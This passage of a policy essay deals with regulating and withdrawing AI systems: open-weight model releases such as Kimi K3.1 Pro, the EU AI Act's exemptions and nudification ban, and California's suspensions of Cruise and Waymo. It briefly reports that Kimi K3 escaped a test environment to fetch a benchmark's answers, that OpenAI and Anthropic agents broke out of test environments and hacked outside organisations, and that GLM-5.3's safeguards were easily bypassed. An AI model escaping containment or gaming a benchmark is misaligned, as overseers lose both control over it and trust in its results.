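Barnett wants governments to restrict training because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors could watch the large data centres where training happens, but to stop people running a published model they would have to watch small clusters of chips everywhere. His plan would ban training above a set amount of computing power and let rival governments check each other's compliance.

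The plan depends on the United States and China both agreeing to inspections, and on dangerous models continuing to need huge clusters. The second condition may not hold for long. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the slow rate, and fewer than 30 at the fast one.

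In the meantime, he recommends that governments find out where existing AI chips are, require location tracking in new ones, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. He would also use export controls to keep chipmaking concentrated, fund research on monitoring chips, require developers to report their models' abilities, and begin exchanging information with rivals. None of this would halt AI development, and a government that only wanted to slow or steer it would need many of the same measures. But they would do little to control a model whose weights are already public.

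### What Moonshot decided before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October 2026. The company promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November, and it published them on that date. During those 12 days, it could still have decided to withhold them.

K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a great deal of extra training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model became steadily better at hacking during this training, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in a later stage of training, then removed both and kept the ordinary coding work.

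Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the version Moonshot published solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

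Removing the material raised the model's failure rate on the tasks from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept about five-sixths of its improvement over K3. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further, so a determined group could probably restore some of what Moonshot removed.

Moonshot also had to decide how much hacking ability was acceptable. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company's rule, to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot judged that K3.1 Pro passed because it was still behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check this judgment because the test is Moonshot's own.

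Governments can also use the time between a model's launch and the release of its weights. British and American officials tested Kimi K3 after its hosted launch on 16 July 2026 and before the planned release of its weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reported that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had initial access. It completed no full exploit in 41 tasks, while the leading American models completed 20. But neither government could have forbidden a Chinese company to release the weights. China's government presumably could, and in October it proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware.

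Testing before release doesn't find everything. Constantin mentions that in August, when the weights were already public, K3 escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot could take this escape into account when it trained K3.1 Pro, but it could not correct the copies of K3 that people had downloaded.

### What oversight remained afterwards

K3.1 Pro's size gives regulators some control over who can run it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can load into memory. Most users will therefore rent access from a company that hosts the model, and a government can order hosts on its own territory to stop. It could also order a site such as Hugging Face, where Moonshot published the weights, to remove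 them. Either step would make the model less convenient to get, but an organisation with a copy and a suitable server could keep running it. The organisation would not need American chips, since Huawei has announced support for running K3.1 Pro on Huawei chips.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down. *The Rules Always Arrive Late* (2026), a blog post by the American AI company Seekr, points out that such an order would bind operators based in the United States but would not affect copies already in circulation or services hosted abroad.

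Regulators have more power over sale and use. A medical regulator can refuse to approve a diagnostic product built on K3.1 Pro, and a court can convict someone who uses the model to hack a bank. Neither has to find every copy of the model. Seekr expects government purchasing rules to matter most, because suppliers who want public contracts would have to document which models they use and how. All these powers work best on organisations that authorities can locate and penalise.

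### The case for publishing weights

In July 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (Tom's Hardware) noted reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban downloadable Chinese models. Four days after those reports, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter had 235 signatories by early August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

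The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that a ban would still be a mistake, partly because open weights increase competition. A start-up or university can build on a strong model without paying to train one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model in September scored three points below the best closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla also describes farmers in East Africa who use a small model on a phone to diagnose disease in cassava leaves offline.

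Open weights also free customers from depending on a single supplier. After the American government's order took Fable 5 offline, Seekr advised companies to set up and test an open-weight fallback for anything critical that relied on one provider. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o could have kept it if OpenAI had published its weights. An open-weight fallback may even help a regulator, because it makes it easier for customers to leave a hosted system that the regulator wants to suspend.

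The signatories argue that many independent teams will find more flaws than one company can. With the weights, researchers can look inside a model and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. Open weights also help people who defend computer networks. When OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fend them off, The Decoder reported. Seekr describes what appears to be the same attack and says the security team first tried closed models, which refused to process the attacker's files.

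Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models, and Tom's Hardware observed that none of the first 25 sold access to a leading closed model. Google and OpenAI, which sell closed models, joined within days, so commercial interest explains the signatures less well. Anthropic, which also sells closed models, did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

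Seekr compares a ban to American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed because the mathematics was already public and other countries sold the software. The comparison works well for models people have already downloaded but less well for future ones, since a government can stop developers in its own country before they publish. An American rule would not bind Moonshot, however, and Mozilla reported in September that the US government had debated a ban and decided against it.

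### How much the lag behind closed models helps

Defenders of open weights also argue that these models add little danger because stronger closed ones are already available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day a public closed model scored as high on a general index. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, because the model stayed the same as time passed. Other major releases were between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind at launch. The lag is longer on hacking, at six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

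A lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software. In August the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks by itself.

But models with similar test scores can pose different risks, because closed models have safeguards that users cannot remove. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked on the protected Claude models tested. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, and British testers had broken through the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 within hours, though Anthropic could repair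 the model afterwards.

### How long a published model matters

An open-weight release is permanent, but it usually matters less over time. Anyone can still download Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but few people would now choose it for difficult work. Moonshot published Kimi K3 and replaced it with a much stronger model about 100 days later. If a model is dangerous because it gives its users an advantage over everyone else, the danger fades as others get something better.

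The danger from an open-weight model lasts if it comes from what the model can do in absolute terms. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing power, the model worked out the flaws behind the fixes and built an attack that could steal passwords from anyone who opened a web page. GLM-5.3 will still be able to do this after better models are released. Firefox's makers can reduce the danger by sending out fixes faster, but there may be no equally quick defence against a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

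A published model can also become more dangerous after its release. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's hacking tasks, and further training on the same base raised the score to 90.5% before the company removed the security material. Few of the people who downloaded K3 could afford that much training, but the cost is falling. The British and American officials who tested K3 in July measured what it could do at the time. Barnett's definition would also require them to estimate what others could turn it into.

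## The EU AI Act and systems already on the market

An open-weight model is hard to withdraw because nobody can find every copy. The law can also protect older systems. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, exempts some of them from its main duties, much as American law grandfathered existing chemicals.

This exemption applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some are stand-alone tools for sensitive decisions, such as hiring, school admissions and access to essential services. Others are part of products already covered by safety rules, such as medical devices. Makers of both kinds must manage risks, check their training data, document how each system works and put it through a conformity assessment to check that it meets the requirements.

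### What Article 111 exempts

Under Article 111, the Act applies to older high-risk systems only if they are later "subject to significant changes in their designs". This exemption has no end date, so a company that does not significantly change its system's design may never have to comply. Organisations that use the system are also exempt. Other laws still apply, including the data protection rules that Italy used against ChatGPT.

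Most other existing systems have a deadline instead. The table combines the dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, which shows the old and new wording, with those in the 2026 amendments.

| Kind of system | On the market before | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until the design changes significantly |
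| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | The same two dates | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| Parts of certain large EU databases | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Generators of text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Must mark their output by 2 December 2026 |

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many kinds of task. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, before the August 2025 cut-off, so it has until August 2027 to make that model comply with the Act. GPT-5 came out five days after the cut-off and got no extra time. The two-year grace period will matter little for many models, because companies often replace chatbot models sooner than that. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT almost 18 months before the deadline.

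### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators fast-tracked it so that the new dates would take effect before the original deadline. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have applied.

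The Omnibus also changed the exemption in Article 111, which had covered high-risk systems on the market before 2 August 2026. It now covers those on the market before the high-risk duties begin to apply. If legislators postpone the duties again, they will exempt more systems without having to amend Article 111.

According to an explanatory note in the Omnibus, the exemption also covers units sold after the cut-off if the company lawfully sold an identical unit before it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms this.

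The delay gives companies 16 more months to release stand-alone systems that will be exempt. Until December 2027, they can also redesign existing systems without losing the exemption. Under the original dates, a system launched in July 2026 and redesigned in March 2027 would have lost its exemption.

How many systems stay exempt depends on how often companies rebuild them. If N systems are exempt at the cut-off and a share u of them changes significantly each month, the number still exempt after m months is

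N(1 − u)^m

If 5% of exempt systems changed each month, 54% would still be exempt after a year and 29% after two. If only 1% changed each month, 79% would still be exempt after two years. The exemption therefore most benefits the makers of software that rarely changes.

### The same hiring tool, sold two days apart

Suppose two companies make identical software that ranks job applicants. Company A makes its first sale on 1 December 2027, the day before the cut-off, and Company B makes its first on 3 December. Company B must complete a conformity assessment before that sale. Company A has none of the high-risk duties and can sell the software to new customers throughout 2028.

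A year later, each company updates its tool. If the update only fixes a display problem, Company A keeps its exemption. If the update replaces the ranking model with one that also scores recorded interviews, Company A must comply in full and Company B must have its tool assessed again. If Company A had designed its tool for public employment agencies, the company would have to comply by August 2030 even without an update.

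The exemption may also discourage improvements. If complying would cost Company A €250,000 and the new model would bring in €150,000, the company will keep the old one. Company B has already paid most of that cost and may update its model. The problem is worse when an update would make the rankings fairer, because the benefit goes mainly to applicants, who don't pay for the tool. But some employers may prefer a tool that has passed an assessment, which would give Company A a reason to comply.

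### What counts as a significant change, and who decides

According to the original Act's explanatory notes, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a significant change is equivalent to a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the maker did not plan for in its first conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

This definition is hard to apply to exempt systems because they may never have had a conformity assessment. If Company A retrains its tool every month on new applicants, there is no approved plan to show whether the retraining was expected. It is also unclear whether a system stays exempt when a company sells it unchanged for a new purpose, such as choosing which employees to dismiss. The notes, which are not binding, refer to changes in "design or intended purpose", but Article 111 itself refers only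 to design.

Nobody has to approve an update to an exempt tool before its release, so in practice the company is the first to decide whether the tool is still exempt. A national regulator can disagree later, and a court can settle the dispute. For systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the regulator is usually the European Commission's AI Office.

Regulators may struggle to check these decisions because the Act does not require exempt companies to keep the technical documents that would show what their designs looked like at the cut-off. Regulators also have limited staff. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, received just over 40 new posts for its work on the Act, according to Koever (2026), *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* ("How the EU wants to curb sexualised deepfakes").

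### The case for giving companies more time

The explanatory notes to the original Act justify the exemption as a way to ensure legal certainty and avoid disrupting people who already use a system. A company that designed a product under one set of rules can reasonably object if new rules suddenly make it unlawful, and its customers may have built their work around the product.

The delay had a more practical cause, as European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for compliance and some countries had not set up their regulators. The European Union argued in the Omnibus that starting on time would have raised costs too much. The law also simplifies paperwork for small and medium-sized firms, which make up most European companies. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented the changes as a way to make Europe more competitive.

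These are good reasons for a delay, but weaker ones for an exemption with no end date. Once the standards exist, makers of older systems can follow them as well as anyone else. Legislators could have set a deadline for private systems, as they did for systems meant for public authorities.

The worry about disruption also doesn't explain why companies can keep selling exempt systems to new customers. An employer planning to buy Company A's tool in 2029 would have nothing to retrain or rebuild if it bought a different one instead. The exemption may even hurt small firms, since a start-up that enters the market in 2028 will bear costs that its older rivals avoid.

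European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, opposed the Omnibus as a retreat from protections the EU had already agreed. Migrants' rights campaigners had earlier objected to the long grace period for EU border databases. In both cases, the people at risk did not choose the system. A rejected job applicant can't make the employer use a different hiring tool, and may not know that software ranked the applications.

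### Banning nudification apps already in use

The Omnibus also banned AI "nudification" apps, which were already widely used to turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic nude or sexual images without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It applied from 2 December 2026, about four months after the Omnibus came into force. The ban covers existing systems because the exemption in Article 111 does not extend to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices.

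A company breaks the EU ban on AI "nudification" apps if it offers a system intended to produce the prohibited images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without major technical changes. The second condition covers general chatbots and image generators, which can stay on the market if their makers block the abuse. Users break the ban only if they set out to make the prohibited material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

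The Commission's November 2025 proposal did not include the ban. Cuatrecasas traces it to the positions that national governments and the European Parliament adopted in March 2026. Earlier that year, people had used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make large numbers of sexual images of real people, including children.

Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Reporters tested them with a realistic image of a person who did not exist. None rejected the image because of its content, and six produced a nude version for free. The test could not show whether any site would have blocked a photograph of a real person, but most seemed to rely on asking users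 to confirm that they had consent.

One site operating under Estonian law appeared to have gone offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Austria had not yet named an authority to enforce the ban, according to the country's Green party, Grüne (2026). The Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. Going through these companies could work even when a site's owner is hard to find, because users need some way to reach the site. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) propose going further by requiring payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve.

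Open-weight models make enforcement harder. Mantzarlis found that at least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's open-weight model. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, had warned against making developers of open models liable for every misuse by others. Koever explains that under the new rules, anyone who removes the safeguards from such a model becomes responsible for the altered version.

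### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). For general-purpose models, the Commission can demand information, run its own evaluations and ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

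The first test may involve OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke out of test environments in summer 2026 and hacked other organisations. The Commission questioned both companies in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

The Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can act on what happened during testing. If it can't, its powers may begin only when a company puts a model on the market, and customers may depend on the model soon afterwards.

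### Why legislators banned one use and exempted others

The lost benefit, switching cost and political cost in the earlier inequality were all low for nudification apps. The ban removes a function that has hardly any lawful use, and general image generators can continue with safeguards. Nobody has to retrain staff, and few users would campaign openly to keep the apps.

The harm was also easy to see, and some of the victims were politicians. Shultz and colleagues found that about one in six women in the European Parliament appeared in sexual deepfakes or were linked to them online, for example by a page connecting their name to a nudification app. They found manipulated images of eight of the women still online. The study came out after the vote, but Lena Schilling, an Austrian member who called for strict enforcement of the ban, had been a target.

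A hiring tool is different because many employers use it for a lawful purpose, and its harm may be visible only in statistics. Banning a practice is also easier than defining how accurate or fair a tool must be, which is partly why standards matter more for high-risk systems.

But legislators banned nudification apps without waiting for guidance, accepting some legal uncertainty because they thought the harm was serious enough. The makers of general image generators had to have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards by 2 December 2026, the same day the Commission published draft guidelines on the ban. Companies and the public have until 8 January 2027 to comment on the draft.

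Legislators could stop the use of an exempt hiring tool by adding that use to the prohibited practices in Article 5, but this would ban it for every company, including those that had met all the high-risk requirements. To make older tools meet the same standards as new ones, legislators would have to amend Article 111.

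## Driverless cars: deployment under permits that can be suspended

California requires permits before a driverless car carries its first paying passenger, so a company that launched first and argued about the law later, as Uber did with taxis, would be breaking a clear rule. The state also applies new rules to companies that already hold permits, whereas the EU lets makers of older high-risk AI systems keep selling them without meeting its new standards. California regulators have taken one company's driverless cars off the road and barred another's from freeways, and both companies complied.

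### Permits for testing and for carrying passengers

Two state agencies issue the permits. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry members of the public.

The DMV issues permits in three stages. A company first tests with a safety driver in the car, then without one, and then applies for a deployment permit, which allows a commercial service. Under rules adopted in April 2026, makers of ordinary-sized cars must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe.

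Few companies have got through all three stages. Thirty-six could test with a driver in June 2026, and six had received a permit to test without one, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, was the only one running a driverless service under a deployment permit.

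The CPUC's permits depend on the DMV's, as CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* explains:

| CPUC programme | Safety driver in the car | Fares | DMV permit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Yes | No | Testing with a driver |
| Driverless pilot | No | No | Testing without a driver |
| Drivered deployment | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| Driverless deployment | No | Yes | Deployment |

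A company that loses its DMV permit therefore can't run the matching passenger service either.

Under its current rules, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California DMV normally has to give 30 days' notice before suspending a deployment permit, for example when a company has ignored its questions or its cars pose an unreasonable risk. It can suspend a permit immediately if the cars are an "imminent hazard", if the company has misrepresented their safety, or if their driving software is under an open federal recall. The company can demand a hearing within 21 days, but an immediate order stays in force in the meantime. In London, by contrast, Uber kept operating throughout its appeals.

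### Cruise loses its permits

Regulators can permit wide deployment early, despite safety concerns. In January 2023 San Francisco's transport authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's plan for citywide commercial service because driverless cars had been blocking streets for minutes or even hours. *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) notes that the city had also asked for safety requirements before any expansion. In August the CPUC let Waymo and Cruise, which General Motors controlled, charge fares throughout the city.

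Within days, Cruise cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. At the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It thought either would be too drastic, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the car braked hard and stopped, then began to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath. It travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour before it stopped again.

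DMV officials met Cruise the next day and saw footage that ended at the first stop. According to the DMV, Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again, and officials learned this only from another government agency. They received the full recording on 13 October and suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV set no end date for the suspension but let Cruise continue testing with safety drivers.

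Even a regulator that can suspend a system in a day must first learn that something is wrong, and the missing footage probably delayed the suspension. The DMV acted 11 days after it received the full recording. At the same pace, it would have acted by mid-October if it had seen all of it at the first meeting.

Cruise never got its driverless permits back. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024, and in February 2025 Cruise confirmed that the passenger service would not return. General Motors could have kept paying for tests with safety drivers, so the exit was partly a business decision. Few riders had probably come to depend on Cruise, because it had been allowed to charge fares across the city for less than eleven weeks.

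### Waymo loses access to freeways

The April 2026 rules gave the DMV milder options. It can now reduce a company's fleet, limit its hours, keep it off certain roads or require a person in each car.

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On 18 May 2026, several of its cars drove into freeway construction zones. One passenger, quoted in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026), described going through cones and swerving around trucks, and wrote that they "felt utterly helpless." Waymo stopped freeway rides, recalled its cars to update their software, and resumed the rides at the end of July.

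The update did not solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. The DMV's spokesman, quoted in the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), said the ban would last until Waymo showed that it had corrected the problem. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

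Waymo also paused freeway rides in the rest of the country, which the order did not require. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on city streets continued, and Fortune reported that month that Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week.

On 20 November Waymo announced two federal recalls, one for driving in closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At the end of the month Waymo still had no fix for the closed-lane problem.

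The DMV's rules appear to let it suspend every car under an open recall, which would mean Waymo's whole California fleet. There was no sign by the end of November that it had done so. Fear of upsetting riders could explain this, but so could the fault itself, which involves driving into closed freeway lanes and can't occur if the cars stay off freeways.

### Why the DMV could withdraw part of the service

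The power to restrict a service by place or use changes the comparison in the earlier inequality. The DMV can apply it to freeways alone and withdraw that part of the service when

H<sub>f</sub> > B<sub>f</sub> + S<sub>f</sub> + P<sub>f</sub>

where the subscript f limits each term to freeway driving. Suppose city driving does 30 units of harm, and stopping it would cost 60 units in lost benefits, switching and politics. Freeway driving does 25 units of harm, and stopping it would cost 15. A regulator that can only withdraw the whole service compares 55 with 75 and leaves it alone. One that can separate the two stops the freeway driving and avoids 25 units of harm for 15.

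California's permits made this separation easy because they already specify where and how a car may drive. A company needs approval before it adds a new type of road, works in a new area, changes its hours or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. Waymo's software could evidently keep its cars off freeways too, since Waymo had done this in May. Other AI systems may be harder to restrict in this way. A chatbot's maker can't block one use as easily, because it often can't tell what a user intends.

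The rules also let officials withdraw permission on a much smaller scale. Police and fire officials can declare an area off limits during an emergency, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

The ban was easier for passengers to accept because they can still drive across the Bay Area by freeway or hire a car with a driver, and neither requires much relearning. According to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026), Waymo can also keep testing on freeways with trained staff in the car, so it can work on a fix without exposing the public to the driverless version.

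Reporting duties probably mattered less in November than they will later. Until April 2026, state rules did not require holders of deployment permits to send the DMV their crash reports, although they did so anyway and federal rules also required reports. The DMV often learned from social media that cars had stalled in traffic. Companies must now report stalls, system failures and mileage every quarter, and pass on police notices of traffic violations within 72 hours. But the notices carry no set penalty. The DMV might also have learned of the 6 November incident without any reporting rule, because a video of it had spread widely online.

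### The cost of withdrawing a safer service

Taking a dangerous car off the road makes people safer only if they switch to something less dangerous. Waymo studied more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance, Fortune reported.

Withdrawing Waymo would not cause all of the other 82 injury crashes, because its cars often drive empty. Between 2023 and September 2025, they carried passengers for 32.3 million of their 61.5 million miles, or 53%. If those passengers had driven themselves the same distance, they would have had about 53 injury crashes for every 18 of Waymo's, or nearly three times as many. The number would be higher if they had used taxis, which also drive empty between trips, and lower if some had taken a bus or stayed at home.

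Waymo has an interest in these results, and they are weak evidence for judging the freeway ban. Its passenger service on freeways was only months old, so city streets probably account for most of the 270 million miles. A count of injury crashes also leaves out near misses, such as a car driving through a work site without hitting anyone. The DMV has good reason to treat such an incident as a warning.

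The injury figures are a much stronger argument against suspending the whole service. Suspending every Waymo car over the freeway incidents would probably have led to more injuries than it prevented, so the DMV's decision to let city driving continue looks sensible.

### Whether a ban would still be possible with more riders

Human drivers are a good substitute for robotaxis only while there are enough of them. If robotaxis provide a share s of the hired rides in a city, replacing them requires human drivers to provide

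s / (1 − s)

times as many extra rides as they already do. At a share of 15%, drivers would need to do about 18% more, which longer hours and higher fares might achieve. At 50% they would have to double their rides, and at 80% they would need to provide five times as many as before. Most adults can still drive, so the skill would not be the main obstacle at first. The city would need people willing to do the work, and cars for them to use.

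A city that depends on one robotaxi company is also in a weaker position than one with several. When the DMV suspended Cruise, Waymo was still operating. If it suspended Waymo today, California would have no other driverless service of similar size, much as the Pentagon once had only one model on its classified networks.

The DMV treated Waymo more mildly than Cruise, but differences between the two cases could explain this. A Cruise car had dragged an injured pedestrian, and the DMV believed the company had misled it. Waymo's freeway incidents hurt nobody, and by 2026 the DMV had the milder power it had lacked in 2023. Dependence on Waymo, which carries far more people than Cruise did, may also have weakened the DMV. A serious fault in Waymo's city driving, where most of its riders are, would be a better test of that.

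Public opinion may help the DMV for now. In a 2026 poll cited by the State Assembly, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and a separate survey found that only about half of San Francisco's pedestrians and cyclists trusted them. Robotaxis affect people who never ride in them. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and the city spent 53 minutes on hold in one call asking the company to move a car. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive. Politicians who restrict robotaxis may therefore lose support among riders but gain it among other residents.

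### Moving authority to Washington

California could also lose some of its power to the federal government. The law firm Covington reports in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn or negate the April rules, and that the state's Teamsters union has threatened to sue. Federal law may already override some of California's design requirements, such as the device that lets emergency workers outside a car talk to the company. In August 2026 the American Trucking Associations backed a bill in Congress for uniform vehicle safety rules across the states (Guthrie, *ATA backs bill to preserve universal vehicle safety regulations*, 2026).

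Carmakers have a reasonable case for one national standard, since designing a different car for each state would be wasteful. But the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal safety agency, does not issue permits like California's. For nearly a decade it has encouraged companies to publish voluntary safety assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on. If Congress stopped states from issuing permits and put nothing in their place, regulators would lose the power to refuse a service before people relied on it and would have to depend mainly on recalls.

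San Francisco has taken its own complaints, including traffic jams on 4 July, to Washington, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). One advantage of a national permit over California's could be that a suspension would apply in every state. The November order did not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, where Waymo stopped its freeway rides voluntarily and can resume them without the DMV's approval.

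## When to wait and when to learn by deploying

California makes companies test driverless cars before they carry paying passengers. Testing delays the benefits of the service, but it reveals some faults before anyone relies on the service. In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land began working out when a delay like this is worthwhile.

### Option value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers someone who must decide whether to develop a natural area before knowing what it is worth. The owner of a valley can build a dam later if it proves valuable, but can't restore the valley after building one. Leaving the valley alone therefore has an extra value, because the owner can still use information that arrives later. Economists call this option value (or, in this literature, quasi-option value). The French economist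 Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

Option value is a reason for caution, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it. Option value also depends on learning something during the delay. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that there is no gain from waiting if nothing can resolve the uncertainty.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the original model assumes information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. They call this "independent learning". The assumption is reasonable for a valley, since biologists can study the wildlife without flooding the valley, but it is less obviously true of a chatbot in schools. Most of the disagreement between the two main economic models of AI adoption comes from this assumption.

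### A two-period example

Suppose an AI system yields 10 units of benefit in each of two periods, but has a 20% chance of proving harmful, in which case keeping it through the second period yields minus 60. Withdrawing it after the first period subtracts w units, which includes the effort of retraining people and rebuilding their work.

If a regulator allows the system now, society gets 10 units in the first period and an expected 8 in the second (80% of 10). Against that, there is a 20% chance of having to pay for withdrawal or put up with the harm, whichever costs less. Deploying now is therefore worth

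18 − 0.2 × min(w, 60)

Now suppose researchers can discover the harm without deployment. A regulator that waits gives up the first 10 units, then releases the system only if it is safe, which is worth 8 units. Waiting is better once w exceeds 50.

That is a high threshold, equal to five periods of benefit. In general, waiting is better when the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful system exceeds the benefit given up by waiting. If the chance of harm were 40%, waiting would be better once w exceeded 25. If withdrawing the system caused no loss, the regulator should deploy at once, because it could undo any mistake.

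### Why Acemoglu and Lensman recommend slow adoption

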